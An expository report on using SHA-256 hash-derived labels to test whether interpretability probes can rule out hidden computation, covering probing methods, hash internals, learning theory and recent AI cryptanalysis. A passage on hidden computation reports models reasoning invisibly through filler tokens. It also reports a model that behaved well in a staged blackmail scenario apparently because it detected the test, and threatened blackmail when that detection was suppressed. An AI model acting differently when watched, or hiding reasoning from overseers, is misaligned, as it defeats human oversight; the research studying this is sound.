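# Cryptographic hash functions as targets that neural networks cannot learn, and what failed probes show about hidden computation

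## What are a cryptographic hash, a probe and a hidden computation?

A cryptographic hash function is a fixed, public algorithm that turns an input of any length into a short string of bits. Its designers aim to make the output impossible to predict without running the algorithm, and the input impossible to recover from the output. Software uses such functions to check passwords, signatures and downloaded files. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside a network to find out whether the network computes some property of its input. A probe may do no better than guessing even when the network does compute the property. Hash functions are a good test case for this problem because anyone who has the algorithm can compute the bits almost instantly, yet the bits look random to a learner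 that sees only inputs and outputs.

### Hash functions

A hash function maps a message of any length to a fixed-length output called a digest, according to *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal standards for these functions. This report uses SHA-256 as its main example, whose digest is always 256 bits long. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies the full algorithm, which accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits, and NIST allows federal agencies to use it wherever they need a secure hash. The algorithm uses no secret key and no randomness, so the same input gives the same digest on every computer. In hexadecimal notation, where each character stands for four bits, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

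NIST expects an approved hash function to resist three kinds of search. It should be infeasible to find a message that produces a given digest (preimage resistance), a second message with the same digest as a given message (second-preimage resistance), or any two different messages that share a digest (collision resistance). Messages that share a digest do exist, because there are far more possible messages than digests, but they should be infeasible to find. NIST rates SHA-256 at 256 bits of strength for preimages and 128 for collisions, which means roughly 2^256 and 2^128 attempts. These ratings follow from the length of the digest and assume that the algorithm has no weakness that would make the search faster, which nobody has proved.

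All three requirements concern an attacker who starts from digests or searches for inputs whose digests match. A neural network trained on pairs of inputs and digests must instead compute the digest from the input, without being given the algorithm. This is hard because hash functions are also designed so that the digest behaves as if it had been drawn at random for each new input. A simple test is to have the network predict a single hash-derived property, which is a label computed from the digest, such as its first bit. That bit is 0 for "hello" and 1 for "abc".

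### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes on the results. Training adjusts the weights. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, and a forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a separate list of activations for each token's position. The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how this list changes from layer to layer. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Later layers add what they compute, and after the last layer a fixed matrix turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

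To train a probe, a researcher picks a property f that has a definite value for every input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher runs a few thousand inputs through the network, records the activations h(x) at some layer, and labels each input x with f(x). The probe is a classifier that learns to predict the label from the activations alone, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, w·h(x) + b, and outputs 1 when the sum is positive. More expressive probes add hidden layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes linear probes as testing whether a property is linearly accessible, and deeper probes as testing whether a more complicated mapping can retrieve it.

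Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used probes to test two explanations of how a network does arithmetic (*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, 2017). Their networks processed expressions such as "ten minus (five plus three)" one word at a time. A network might work out each bracket before combining it with the rest, or it might keep a running total and track only whether to add or subtract the next number. The two strategies need different intermediate values at each word, so the researchers trained probes to predict those values from the hidden activations. The results fitted the running-total strategy.

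Researchers should judge a probe by its score on held-out inputs, meaning inputs not used to fit it. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can generally fit any labels on 4,000 examples, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training inputs is uninformative. Researchers also need to choose the layer without using the test inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of how language models keep track of which item in a prompt goes with which, fits the probe on the first third of the trials, chooses the layer using the second third, and reports the score on the remaining 200 trials.

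A probe's score also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer is disputable for many properties of language, but it is easy for a balanced bit, one that is 0 and 1 equally often, because guessing with no information gives a chance accuracy of 50 per cent.

Random guessing on a finite test set usually scores slightly above or below 50 per cent. Each guess is right with probability one half, so its variance is 0.25 and the standard error of the score over n independent inputs is √(0.25/n). With n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and about 95 in 100 guessers score between 49 and 51 per cent. With n = 200, it is 3.5 points. If a researcher probed 40 layers that held nothing relevant, scored each on 200 inputs and reported the best, the reported score would typically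 be 57 or 58 per cent, assuming the layers' errors were independent. A test on 10,000 inputs also can't distinguish a probe whose true accuracy is 50.2 per cent from a guesser. The researcher would need about 250,000 inputs for that 0.2-point difference to equal two standard errors.

### Hidden computation

Hidden computation is work that a model does inside its layers but does not show in its written output. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic told its model Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Claude wrote only the sentence. While it wrote, the researchers inspected its activations with a tool that lists the words a given pattern makes the model more likely to produce later. The list contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

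A model's own account of how it reached an answer can be wrong as well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) warned of "unauditable, hidden computations" in language models. The paper describes a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to say whether a list contains three entries whose digits sum to zero modulo 10 in every position. The network failed on the harder lists when it had to answer immediately, but solved the task perfectly when it could process a row of dots first. The dots are the same for every problem, so reading them doesn't reveal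 what the network computed. The network needed specialised training to use the dots, and the commercial models of the time gained nothing from such filler text on standard benchmarks.

Two years later, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that filler did help many models. They gave 13 frontier models fixed filler, such as number sequences or lists of animals, and accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. Filler also let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without doing worse on its main task. Inserting tokens also changes positions and attention patterns, so Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to extra computation.

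People look for hidden computation largely because much oversight of AI systems consists of reading what they write, which can miss things. Anthropic describes a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in it, but the words "fake" and "fictional" showed up in its activations before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words, the model threatened blackmail some of the time, so its good behaviour seems to have depended in part on detecting the test.

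### From a failed probe to an absent computation

An auditor wants to rule out hidden computations, and a probe seems like an easy way to do it. If a probe for property f scores at chance, the auditor infers that the model does not compute f.

Hupkes and colleagues took low probe accuracy as a sign that information is absent. They reasoned that if a network computes some piece of information, "it should be possible to extract this information from its internal state space". Belinkov quotes similar statements and a more cautious one, that a failed probe means the property is either missing or not encoded in a useful way. More recently, Barez and colleagues include the inference from low accuracy to "not encoded" in their list of inappropriate uses of probing, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a probe can prove absence only if it loses nothing from the activations it reads.

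The trouble is that the inference runs together four claims:

- The model computes f: somewhere in the forward pass, its own layers carry out steps that produce the value of f.
- Its activations determine f: at the layer under study, inputs with different values of f never give the same activations, so some function g satisfies g(h(x)) = f(x) for every x.
- A probe can learn to read f: a particular kind of classifier, given a particular number of examples, predicts f better than chance on held-out inputs.
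- The model uses f: a change to the internal value of f would change the output.

Parity is enough to distinguish them. A string of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and parity 0 otherwise. Suppose three small networks each receive 20 random bits.

One of these networks copies all 20 bits from layer to layer and outputs the first. It never computes parity, yet its activations determine parity, since anyone who has the bits can count the ones. A linear probe trained on these activations fails to predict parity. Whatever value a single bit takes, the parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so ordinary training leaves all the probe's weights near zero. A probe with hidden layers can represent parity and might learn it, but then the probe is computing parity, not the network.

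The same ambiguity arises with real models. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), simple probes recovered the correct answers to arithmetic questions with over 90 per cent accuracy, including cases where the model's own answer was wrong. The activations may have held the answers, or the probes may have learned to do the arithmetic themselves. The first explanation seems more likely, because probes could read the operands almost perfectly in early layers but could predict the answer well only in deeper ones. A probe that did the arithmetic itself should have succeeded as soon as the operands were available.

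Now take a network that also outputs the first bit, but in which one unit computes the parity and no later layer uses that unit. The simplest probe can recover the parity perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on it. *Legible Failures* reports a similar result in language models. When the models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the correct pairing more often than its baseline did, by a margin of 0.196 across 14 models. To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's team gave Claude a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and found an internal pattern for "spider" before it answered 8. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6.

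The remaining network computes the parity in its early layers, then selects its first input bit if the parity is 0 and its second if the parity is 1. Its later layers keep only the selected bit, which the network outputs. That bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the parity is, so a probe for the parity on a late layer has 50 per cent accuracy, however powerful it is and however many examples it gets, even though the network computed the parity and used it.

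A researcher can guard against that failure by probing every layer, but this doesn't help with the network that merely copies its input. A hash also makes it far harder than parity does to read a property from bits that determine it. If the input is a few hundred bits long, too many for any table of answers, and the label is the first bit of its SHA-256 digest, the copied bits still determine the label because the digest depends only on the input. A hash has a practical advantage too, because a researcher can build one network that computes SHA-256 and another that does not, and know which is which before training any probe. By contrast, nobody can say for certain whether a language model computes "this is a test".

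## Why do the output bits of SHA-256 look random?

A hash-derived property is a useful test for probes only if a learner can't pick it up from examples. Nobody has proved that this holds for SHA-256. The evidence for it is the algorithm's construction, which anyone can inspect, and the record of attempts to break it.

### The algorithm step by step

SHA-256 processes a message in blocks of 512 bits, so it starts by padding the message to a multiple of that length. It appends a 1, then enough 0s to leave 64 bits free in the last block, and fills those 64 bits with the length of the message. In NIST's example, the 24-bit message "abc" is padded to a block consisting of those 24 bits, a 1, 423 zeros and the number 24 as a 64-bit binary number. Any message of up to 447 bits, or 55 ordinary characters, fits into one block.

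The algorithm keeps eight 32-bit numbers, called registers and labelled a to h. Their starting values come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. For example, the square root of 2 is 1.41421…, and register a starts with the first 32 bits of its fractional part, which are 6a09e667 in hexadecimal. The 64 round constants, K₀ to K₆₃, come from the cube roots of the first 64 primes in the same way. Choosing the values by such a simple rule leaves a designer little room to hide a weakness in them.

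Each round also takes in one 32-bit word of the message. The block supplies only sixteen words, W₀ to W₁₅, so the algorithm computes another 48 from them. This list of 64 words is the message schedule:

```
Wₜ = σ₁(Wₜ₋₂) + Wₜ₋₇ + σ₀(Wₜ₋₁₅) + Wₜ₋₁₆
```

The plus sign means addition modulo 2^32, which is ordinary addition that drops any carry out of the top bit. The function σ₀ takes three copies of a word, rotates one right by 7 places and another right by 18, shifts the third right by 3, and combines them with XOR. XOR gives a 1 in each position where an odd number of the copies have a 1. A rotation brings the bits that fall off the right end back in on the left, while a shift discards them. The function σ₁ does the same with rotations of 17 and 19 and a shift of 10.

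For "abc", W₀ is 61626380 (the codes of the three letters, then the 1 from the padding), W₁₅ is 24, and the fourteen words between them are zero. W₁₆ is the same as W₀, but W₁₈ is 7da86405, in which the letters are no longer recognisable.

A round then computes two temporary values from the registers:

```
T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + Kₜ + Wₜ
T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)
```

Σ₀ is the XOR of three rotations of a, by 2, 13 and 22 places, and Σ₁ does the same to e with 6, 11 and 25. Ch, short for "choose", works on each of the 32 bit positions separately. It outputs the bit from f where e has a 1, and the bit from g where e has a 0. Maj outputs whichever value at least two of its three input bits have. Each register then takes the old value of the one before it, so b takes the old a and c takes the old b, except that e becomes d + T₁ and a becomes T₁ + T₂. In the first round for "abc", T₁ is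 54da50e8 and T₂ is 08909ae5, so the new a is 5d6aebcd. Each round computes only two new register values, so it takes four rounds to replace all eight.

After the 64th round, the algorithm adds to each register the value it had before the block. The result is the starting state for the next block, or the digest if there are no more blocks.

Without that last addition, an attacker could start from a digest and work back through any block. Anyone who knows the message words can run a round backwards, because six of the eight old registers are still in the new state, one place along, and subtraction recovers the other two. Such an attacker could compute about 2^128 states forwards from the start and about 2^128 backwards from the digest, and expect to find a state on both lists. That match would give a message with the digest, when finding one should take 2^256 attempts.

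One block takes 600 additions modulo 2^32, along with the rotations and bitwise operations, and an ordinary laptop finishes it in under a microsecond.

### Why XOR and addition resist algebra together

If SHA-256 used only XOR, rotations and shifts, each digest bit would be the XOR of a fixed set of message bits, possibly flipped. A learner could find that set by solving linear equations, with only about 450 examples for one-block messages. A version that used only addition modulo 2^32 would be just as easy to solve, with linear equations in whole numbers instead of bits. SHA-256 alternates between the two kinds of operation, so neither kind of linear equation describes it.

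The output bits of SHA-256 look random because of the carries in its additions. In four-bit arithmetic, 0111 + 0000 is 0111 and 0111 + 0001 is 1000, so flipping the last bit of the second number changes all four bits of the sum. If the first number is 0110 instead, the sums are 0110 and 0111, and the same flip changes only one bit. With XOR in place of addition, the flip would change exactly one bit in both cases. The effect of a flip under addition depends on the other number, and no fixed XOR of input bits can reproduce that.

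It is possible to write a sum in terms of single bits, but the formula is enormous. Bit i of x + y is xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ cᵢ, where ⊕ is XOR and cᵢ is the carry into that position. The next carry is the majority of the same three bits, which as a polynomial is

```
cᵢ₊₁ = xᵢyᵢ ⊕ xᵢcᵢ ⊕ yᵢcᵢ
```

Each carry thus contains the previous carry twice, multiplied by a different new bit each time, plus one new term, so the number of terms grows as 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The formula for the top bit of a single 32-bit sum has 2^31 + 1 terms, more than two billion, and the longest multiply 32 bits. SHA-256 performs 600 such additions, most of them on the results of earlier ones.

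XOR is no easier to express in ordinary arithmetic. XORing a number with 1 adds 1 if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, so even this simple case is not a fixed addition.

When words are added, carries only move upwards, so bit i of the sum depends only on the bits at position i and below, and the lowest bit is a plain XOR. Without rotations and shifts, the lowest bits of the registers would never depend on the higher ones, and a learner could study them separately. Rotating a word moves high bits, which depend on long chains of carries, to the bottom, where they start new chains in the next addition.

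### The avalanche effect

Cryptographers call it the avalanche effect when a small change to the input changes about half of the output bits. The codes for "h" and "H" differ in one bit, so "hello" and "Hello" are as close as two different messages can be. Their digests are:

```
hello  2cf24dba 5fb0a30e 26e83b2a c5b9e29e
       1b161e5c 1fa7425e 73043362 938b9824
Hello  185f8db3 2271fe25 f561a6fc 938b2e26
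       4306ec30 4eda5180 07d17648 26381969
```

The two outputs differ in 125 of their 256 bits. Two strings of 256 coin flips would differ in 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 125 is well within the range expected by chance.

The flipped bit is in W₀, so in the first round it changes T₁ by exactly 2^29, which in turn changes registers a and e. In the next round, Σ₀ and Σ₁ copy every changed bit to three positions, and carries may extend each of those changes. Ch and Maj pass some changes on and block others, depending on the values in the neighbouring registers. From W₁₆ onwards, the message schedule also feeds the original difference back in.

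The avalanche effect alone doesn't explain why digests look random, because some functions with a perfect avalanche are trivial to learn. Suppose each output bit is the XOR of a random half of the input bits. Flipping any input bit then flips about half of the outputs, yet linear algebra can recover the whole function from a few hundred examples. In that function, a given input bit always flips the same outputs, whereas in SHA-256 the set of flipped outputs changes from message to message, depending on the carries and on which changes pass through Ch and Maj. A learner that has seen the effect of a flip on one message therefore can't reuse it on another.

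### How small the correlations are

We can define "looks random" more exactly by comparing the function with one that really is random. To build a random function from n input bits to a single output bit, we toss a coin once for each of the 2^n inputs to fix its output. We then try to predict the function with a parity of the input bits, which is the XOR of some chosen subset of them. The correlation between the two is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

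Each input contributes either +1/2^n or −1/2^n to the correlation, with equal probability. The sum of these 2^n contributions has mean 0 and variance 2^n × (1/2^n)² = 2^(−n), so the correlation has a typical size of 2^(−n/2). With 64 free input bits, that is 2^(−32), or about one part in four billion. A learner that used the parity as its guess would be right 50.00000001 per cent of the time.

A learner has to estimate a correlation from examples, and the standard error of an estimate from m examples is about 1/√m. Reducing that error to 2^(−32) takes m = 2^64 examples, which is also the number of different inputs. The learner would therefore need the outputs for roughly all the inputs before it could distinguish one of the function's regularities from noise. A machine computing a billion digests a second would need nearly 600 years to produce that many examples.

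Searching for a better parity helps only a little. For any function that maps n input bits to a single bit, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to 1. A digest bit made only of XORs would concentrate this whole sum on one parity and be easy to learn. A random function spreads the sum almost evenly, so with 64 input bits, even the best of the 2^64 parities typically has a correlation of only nine or ten times 2^(−32).

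The individual parts of SHA-256 are much more predictable than this. Maj agrees with each of its inputs three times out of four, a correlation of 1/2, and so does Ch with f. If a prediction passes through k such steps and their errors are independent, the correlations multiply to 2^(−k). Thirty-two steps reduce the correlation to 2^(−32), and a path through 64 rounds includes far more. Independence is an approximation, though, and dependent errors could leave a larger correlation somewhere.

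The same counting argument applies to predictors other than parities. There are 2^16,000,000 networks with a million 16-bit weights, yet the best of them would have a correlation of only about one in a million with a random function of 64 bits. Unlike a random function, SHA-256 has a description of only a few pages, and a program that follows it predicts every bit perfectly. The correlations can therefore be this small only for predictors chosen without using the algorithm. Hash-based tests rely on the assumption that a learner that sees only examples will find only predictors of this kind.

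Cryptographers assume that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, but no one has proved it, and taken literally it is false in one known respect. The digest is the algorithm's entire final state, so anyone who knows the digest and length of a secret message can resume the computation and get the digest of a longer message that starts with the secret one and its padding. Nobody could do that with a random function. The flaw doesn't affect tasks where all the messages are short and of the same length, but it shows that SHA-256 can look random in every statistical test and still have structure for someone who knows where to look. The next section covers what mathematicians can prove about learning such functions, and for which functions they can prove it.

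### The best public attacks

People trust SHA-256 largely because attacks on it have failed. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) attributes this trust to the function's resilience after more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. Since attacks on the full function fail, cryptanalysts measure progress by how many rounds, which they call steps, an attack can handle.

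The number of rounds that collision attacks could break barely grew for a long time. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collisions, which a computer can actually produce, for 27 rounds in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first theoretical attack on 31 rounds dates from 2013 and that nobody had added a round in more than a decade.

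Then the record rose by seven rounds within months. Besides the 37-round attack by Zhang and colleagues, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the first practical collision attack on 35 rounds. In June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 38 rounds with an attack that takes 2^104.3 computations, about 14 million times fewer than the 2^128 of a plain search but still far too many to run. The paper also reduced the 36-round attack to 2^58.1 computations, which is practical. Its method yields no effective attack on 39 rounds of SHA-256.

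The 35-round attack shows what the remaining rounds protect against. The attacker looks for two messages for which only nine of the first 35 words of the message schedule differ: W₄ to W₈, W₁₂, W₁₃, W₂₀ and W₂₂. These words are chosen so that the differences in the registers cancel after W₂₂, and both messages then go through identical rounds until W₃₅. The schedule computes W₃₅ from W₃₃, W₂₈, W₂₀ and W₁₉. Of these only W₂₀ differs, so nothing can cancel its effect and W₃₅ must differ too. Since the numbering starts at zero, W₃₅ enters in the 36th round, so the collision holds for only 35 rounds.

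Moving the pattern of differences one word later extends the attack by a round, but more of the cancelling then has to happen by luck, in rounds where the attacker has no free message words left to control it. The odds at 38 rounds were too poor for the first of these two papers. The second reached 38 rounds by searching for better patterns, but met the same obstacle at 39.

Preimage attacks reach more rounds but save much less work. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented the first on 46 and 47 rounds; the previous record was 45. The paper describes its results as the first improvements in a decade in theoretical attacks on SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256.

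| Attack on SHA-256 | Rounds, of 64 | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 35 | practical | Li and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Collision | 36 | practical cost, 2^58.1 | Li and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Collision | 38 | theoretical, 2^104.3 | Li and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Preimage | 47 | theoretical | Guo and colleagues, February 2026 |

These attackers are in a much stronger position than a learner because they know the algorithm and, in a collision attack, construct both messages bit by bit. Even for the reduced versions, none of the attacks predicts a digest bit of an ordinary message. They therefore don't show how many rounds it takes for digest bits to become unpredictable to a trained network. Experiments on reduced-round hashes, covered later, test this directly.

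Faster hardware would not help much either. In a Chinese news report from December, *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026), an executive at the security company Tenable sees no public evidence that AI can speed up a brute-force search of SHA-256, even combined with a quantum computer. The best general quantum search needs about 2^128 steps to find a preimage. The executive estimates that this would take about 800 million times the age of the universe at a trillion steps a second.

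### Why designers expect no shortcut

Symmetric ciphers, which encrypt and decrypt with the same secret key, have much in common with hash functions. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (July 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why these ciphers resist attack by comparing their design to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. Their steps are quick to apply and deliberately hard to untangle. Public-key cryptography can't be built that way, because it needs a mathematical problem that is hard to reverse except for whoever holds the private key. Few such problems are known, and all of them have a great deal of structure. Green thinks too few people have studied them to be sure that no good attacks remain.

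Two days later, Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a designer of the hash function BLAKE3, took up the argument in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026). He describes BLAKE3 as a long sequence of XORs, modular additions and rotations, and holds that "there's no other way to describe it". A designer tries to remove every symmetry or pattern that would let an attacker replace the computation with something simpler. If the designer succeeds, the equations linking input bits to output bits have the highest possible degree and a great many terms, as a random function's would. SHA-256 uses the same three operations, along with Ch and Maj, so the description fits it nearly as well.

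Aumasson's other reasons are about how attackers work. Nearly all attacks on symmetric designs are variants of one idea, which is to introduce a difference in the input and look for a statistical trace of it in the output. People have explored that idea thoroughly. Cryptanalysis is also partly experimental. Cryptanalysts often find a bias by running a reduced version of a design many times, without knowing why the bias is there. They can measure a bias of about 2^(−10) with around a million samples, and from it infer smaller biases that would need too many samples to observe.

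The lack of structure has a drawback, according to Aumasson, because structure makes proofs possible. The hash function VSH uses operations like those of the RSA public-key system, and its designers could prove that finding collisions is hard, but it turned out not to resist preimage attacks. SHA-256 lacks the structure that such a proof needs. This lack of structure makes its digests look random to a learner, but it is also a reason why nobody can prove that they do.

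It is less clear how much cryptanalysts' past failures show. After ten years of little progress, the collision record rose from 31 rounds to 38 in a few months, through a familiar kind of attack and better automated searches. This suggests that cryptanalysts had not exhausted the known methods, and that the lack of progress was weak evidence that the next round was out of reach. The new record still leaves a wide margin, since SHA-256 has 64 rounds.

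### What AI cryptanalysis changed in 2026

Green and Aumasson were responding to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which reported two attacks found mostly by the model Claude Mythos Preview for roughly $100,000 each.

One attack is on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, which reduced the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38. The other attack is on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. According to Green, it still takes 2^89 operations, after the attacker has obtained the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages.

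This is roughly what the argument from structure predicts. HAWK had a symmetry to find and lost about half of its effective key length, while an already infeasible attack on AES became faster by only a constant factor. Green considers the AES result much less interesting.

A result on the cipher LEA in the same post fits less well. LEA consists of additions, rotations and XORs, a mixture meant to leave no structure that an attacker can exploit. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 units of work. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, but a model evidently can make large gains on a design without obvious structure, at least when the number of rounds is low. For hash functions, Anthropic reported that preliminary experiments improved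 attacks on SHA-1, an older relative of SHA-256, and on Poseidon, but by less than a factor of ten. A modest result from a short attempt is not strong evidence of security, since the AES attack took days of work and several messages urging the model to continue after it initially responded that there was nothing to find.

Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *CryptanalysisBench*. They gave five models the source code of 191 cryptographic schemes and ran the attacks that the models wrote. The schemes include 50 hash functions that lost the competition for the SHA-3 standard, but not SHA-256. The models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the 49 schemes with a known practical attack. Some of the hash functions were easy to break. In Khichidi-1, for instance, the internal state collapses to a single 32-bit word, so collisions take almost no effort to find.

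The other 142 schemes had no practical attack that anyone could run quickly. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, but only two through a design flaw, and neither of those two was a hash function. The full-strength hashes they broke, Twister and Blender, had bugs in their reference code. The models did better on weakened versions. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest of the five, broke 36 per cent of the easiest variants and 17 per cent of the hardest, including some reduced hashes. It used a general-purpose solver on reduced versions of the hash functions Skein and MD6, but the solver did not finish in time.

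All these models worked from the algorithm, which a network trained on examples is not given. Better AI cryptanalysis would not by itself make digest bits learnable from examples, but it could reveal a previously unknown regularity in SHA-256 that a learner might then be able to learn.

The most serious announcement came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models and had discovered, independently of the other, that some of the cryptographic methods in use on the internet are weaker than people thought. The problem lies in the mathematics of these methods, not in faulty code. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) points out that the US National Security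 Agency had not named them either when it called for faster migration to new algorithms three days earlier. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, understands that the advance concerns at least one widely used public-key system, though nobody has shared the discovery with it.

SHA-256 is probably not affected. The companies say their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the replacements meant to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions for its security, and several of its approved versions use SHA-256. A practical way to find SHA-256 preimages would break those versions and contradict the companies' statement. However, nothing the companies have published rules out a regularity in the digest bits that is too weak to forge a signature but strong enough for a learner to detect.

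## What does learning theory prove about functions like these?

Learning theorists can prove that no efficient learner predicts certain functions from examples, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The proofs concern families of functions that share one algorithm and differ in a secret key. SHA-256 has no key, so the proofs do not apply to it directly.

### Learning from examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the definition of efficient learning that theorists still use. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the results that followed. In Valiant's model, a learner receives pairs (x, f(x)). The inputs x come independently from some distribution, and f is an unknown member of a known set of functions, called the concept class. The learner outputs a hypothesis h, a program that predicts f(x)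 for new inputs. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new input from the same distribution.

An algorithm learns the class if, for every f in the class, every input distribution, and any accuracy target ε and confidence target δ, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis with error at most ε. This is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The algorithm is efficient if its running time and the number of examples it uses grow only polynomially with the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ.

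Conjunctions, such as "bit 1 is 1 and bit 4 is 0", are easy to learn in this sense. The learner starts with every possible condition on every bit and deletes each condition that some positive example violates. There are 3^20 conjunctions on 20 bits, about 3.5 billion. If a conjunction is wrong on more than a tenth of inputs, the probability that it agrees with all of m random examples is below 0.9^m. With 270 examples, the chance that any such conjunction agrees with all of them is below 1 per cent.

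The same counting argument works for any finite class. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even enormous classes need few examples. But the argument doesn't provide a way to find a candidate that fits the examples, and for some classes finding one takes far too long.

The hypothesis can take any form that runs efficiently, so a proof that no efficient learner succeeds applies to every kind of model, including neural networks of any architecture.

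### Pseudorandom function families

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, defined the families that provide the hardest examples. They called them poly-random collections, but they are now usually called pseudorandom function families. Each function F_s in the family has a key s, a string of n random bits. Anyone who has s can quickly compute F_s(x) for any input x. Without s, no efficient test can distinguish F_s from a truly random function R.

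A test here is an algorithm D that can request the function's value at any inputs it likes, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, state the requirement with two numbers, a limit t on the size of the test and a limit γ on its success:

```
| Pr[D accepts F_s] − Pr[D accepts R] | ≤ γ
```

The probabilities are over the random choice of the key s and the function R. For a strong family, t is far beyond any feasible computation and γ is close to zero.

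Putting a secret key in front of the input turns SHA-256 into a candidate family of pseudorandom functions. Let s have 256 bits and x have 64, and let F_s(x) be the first bit of the SHA-256 digest of s followed by x. All the messages have the same length, so length-extension attacks do not apply. The family has 2^256 members, a tiny share of the 2^(2^64) functions from 64 bits to one bit. With unlimited time, one could distinguish F_s from a random function by trying every key, but cryptographers expect that no feasible test can do so.

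Goldreich and colleagues also built families whose security they could prove from a simpler assumption. They started with a generator G, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. The key is the root of a binary tree. The left half of G's output on the key goes to the left child and the right half to the right child, and the same step fills every lower level. The bits of x describe a path down the tree, and F_s(x) is the string at the end of that path. With 64-bit inputs the tree has 2^64 leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 64 runs of G.

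To prove that this family is pseudorandom, they replaced the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. After the last replacement, the leaves form a random function. If a test could detect the whole change with a gap of γ, then at least one of the 64 replacements would account for a gap of γ/64. That replacement only swaps outputs of G for random strings, so the test would also break G.

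Later work showed that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and nobody has proved that any exist. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, then there are no one-way functions, and every class of small circuits has an efficient learner. All the hardness results for unrestricted learners therefore depend on an unproved assumption.

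### From a learner to a test

Suppose that a learner predicts F_s on new inputs with accuracy 1/2 + e, after seeing q examples. The following test uses it to distinguish F_s from a random function:

1. The test receives access to a function f, which is either F_s or R.
2. It runs the learner and supplies f's values as the training examples.
3. It picks a new input x* that was not among the q examples and records the learner's prediction for it.
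4. It requests f(x*) and accepts if the prediction was right.

If f is F_s, the test accepts with probability 1/2 + e. If f is R, the value at x* is a fair random bit independent of everything the learner has seen, so the test accepts with probability 1/2. These probabilities differ by e, and the test takes hardly more time than the learner. So if e is larger than γ and the learner runs within the limit t, the family is not pseudorandom.

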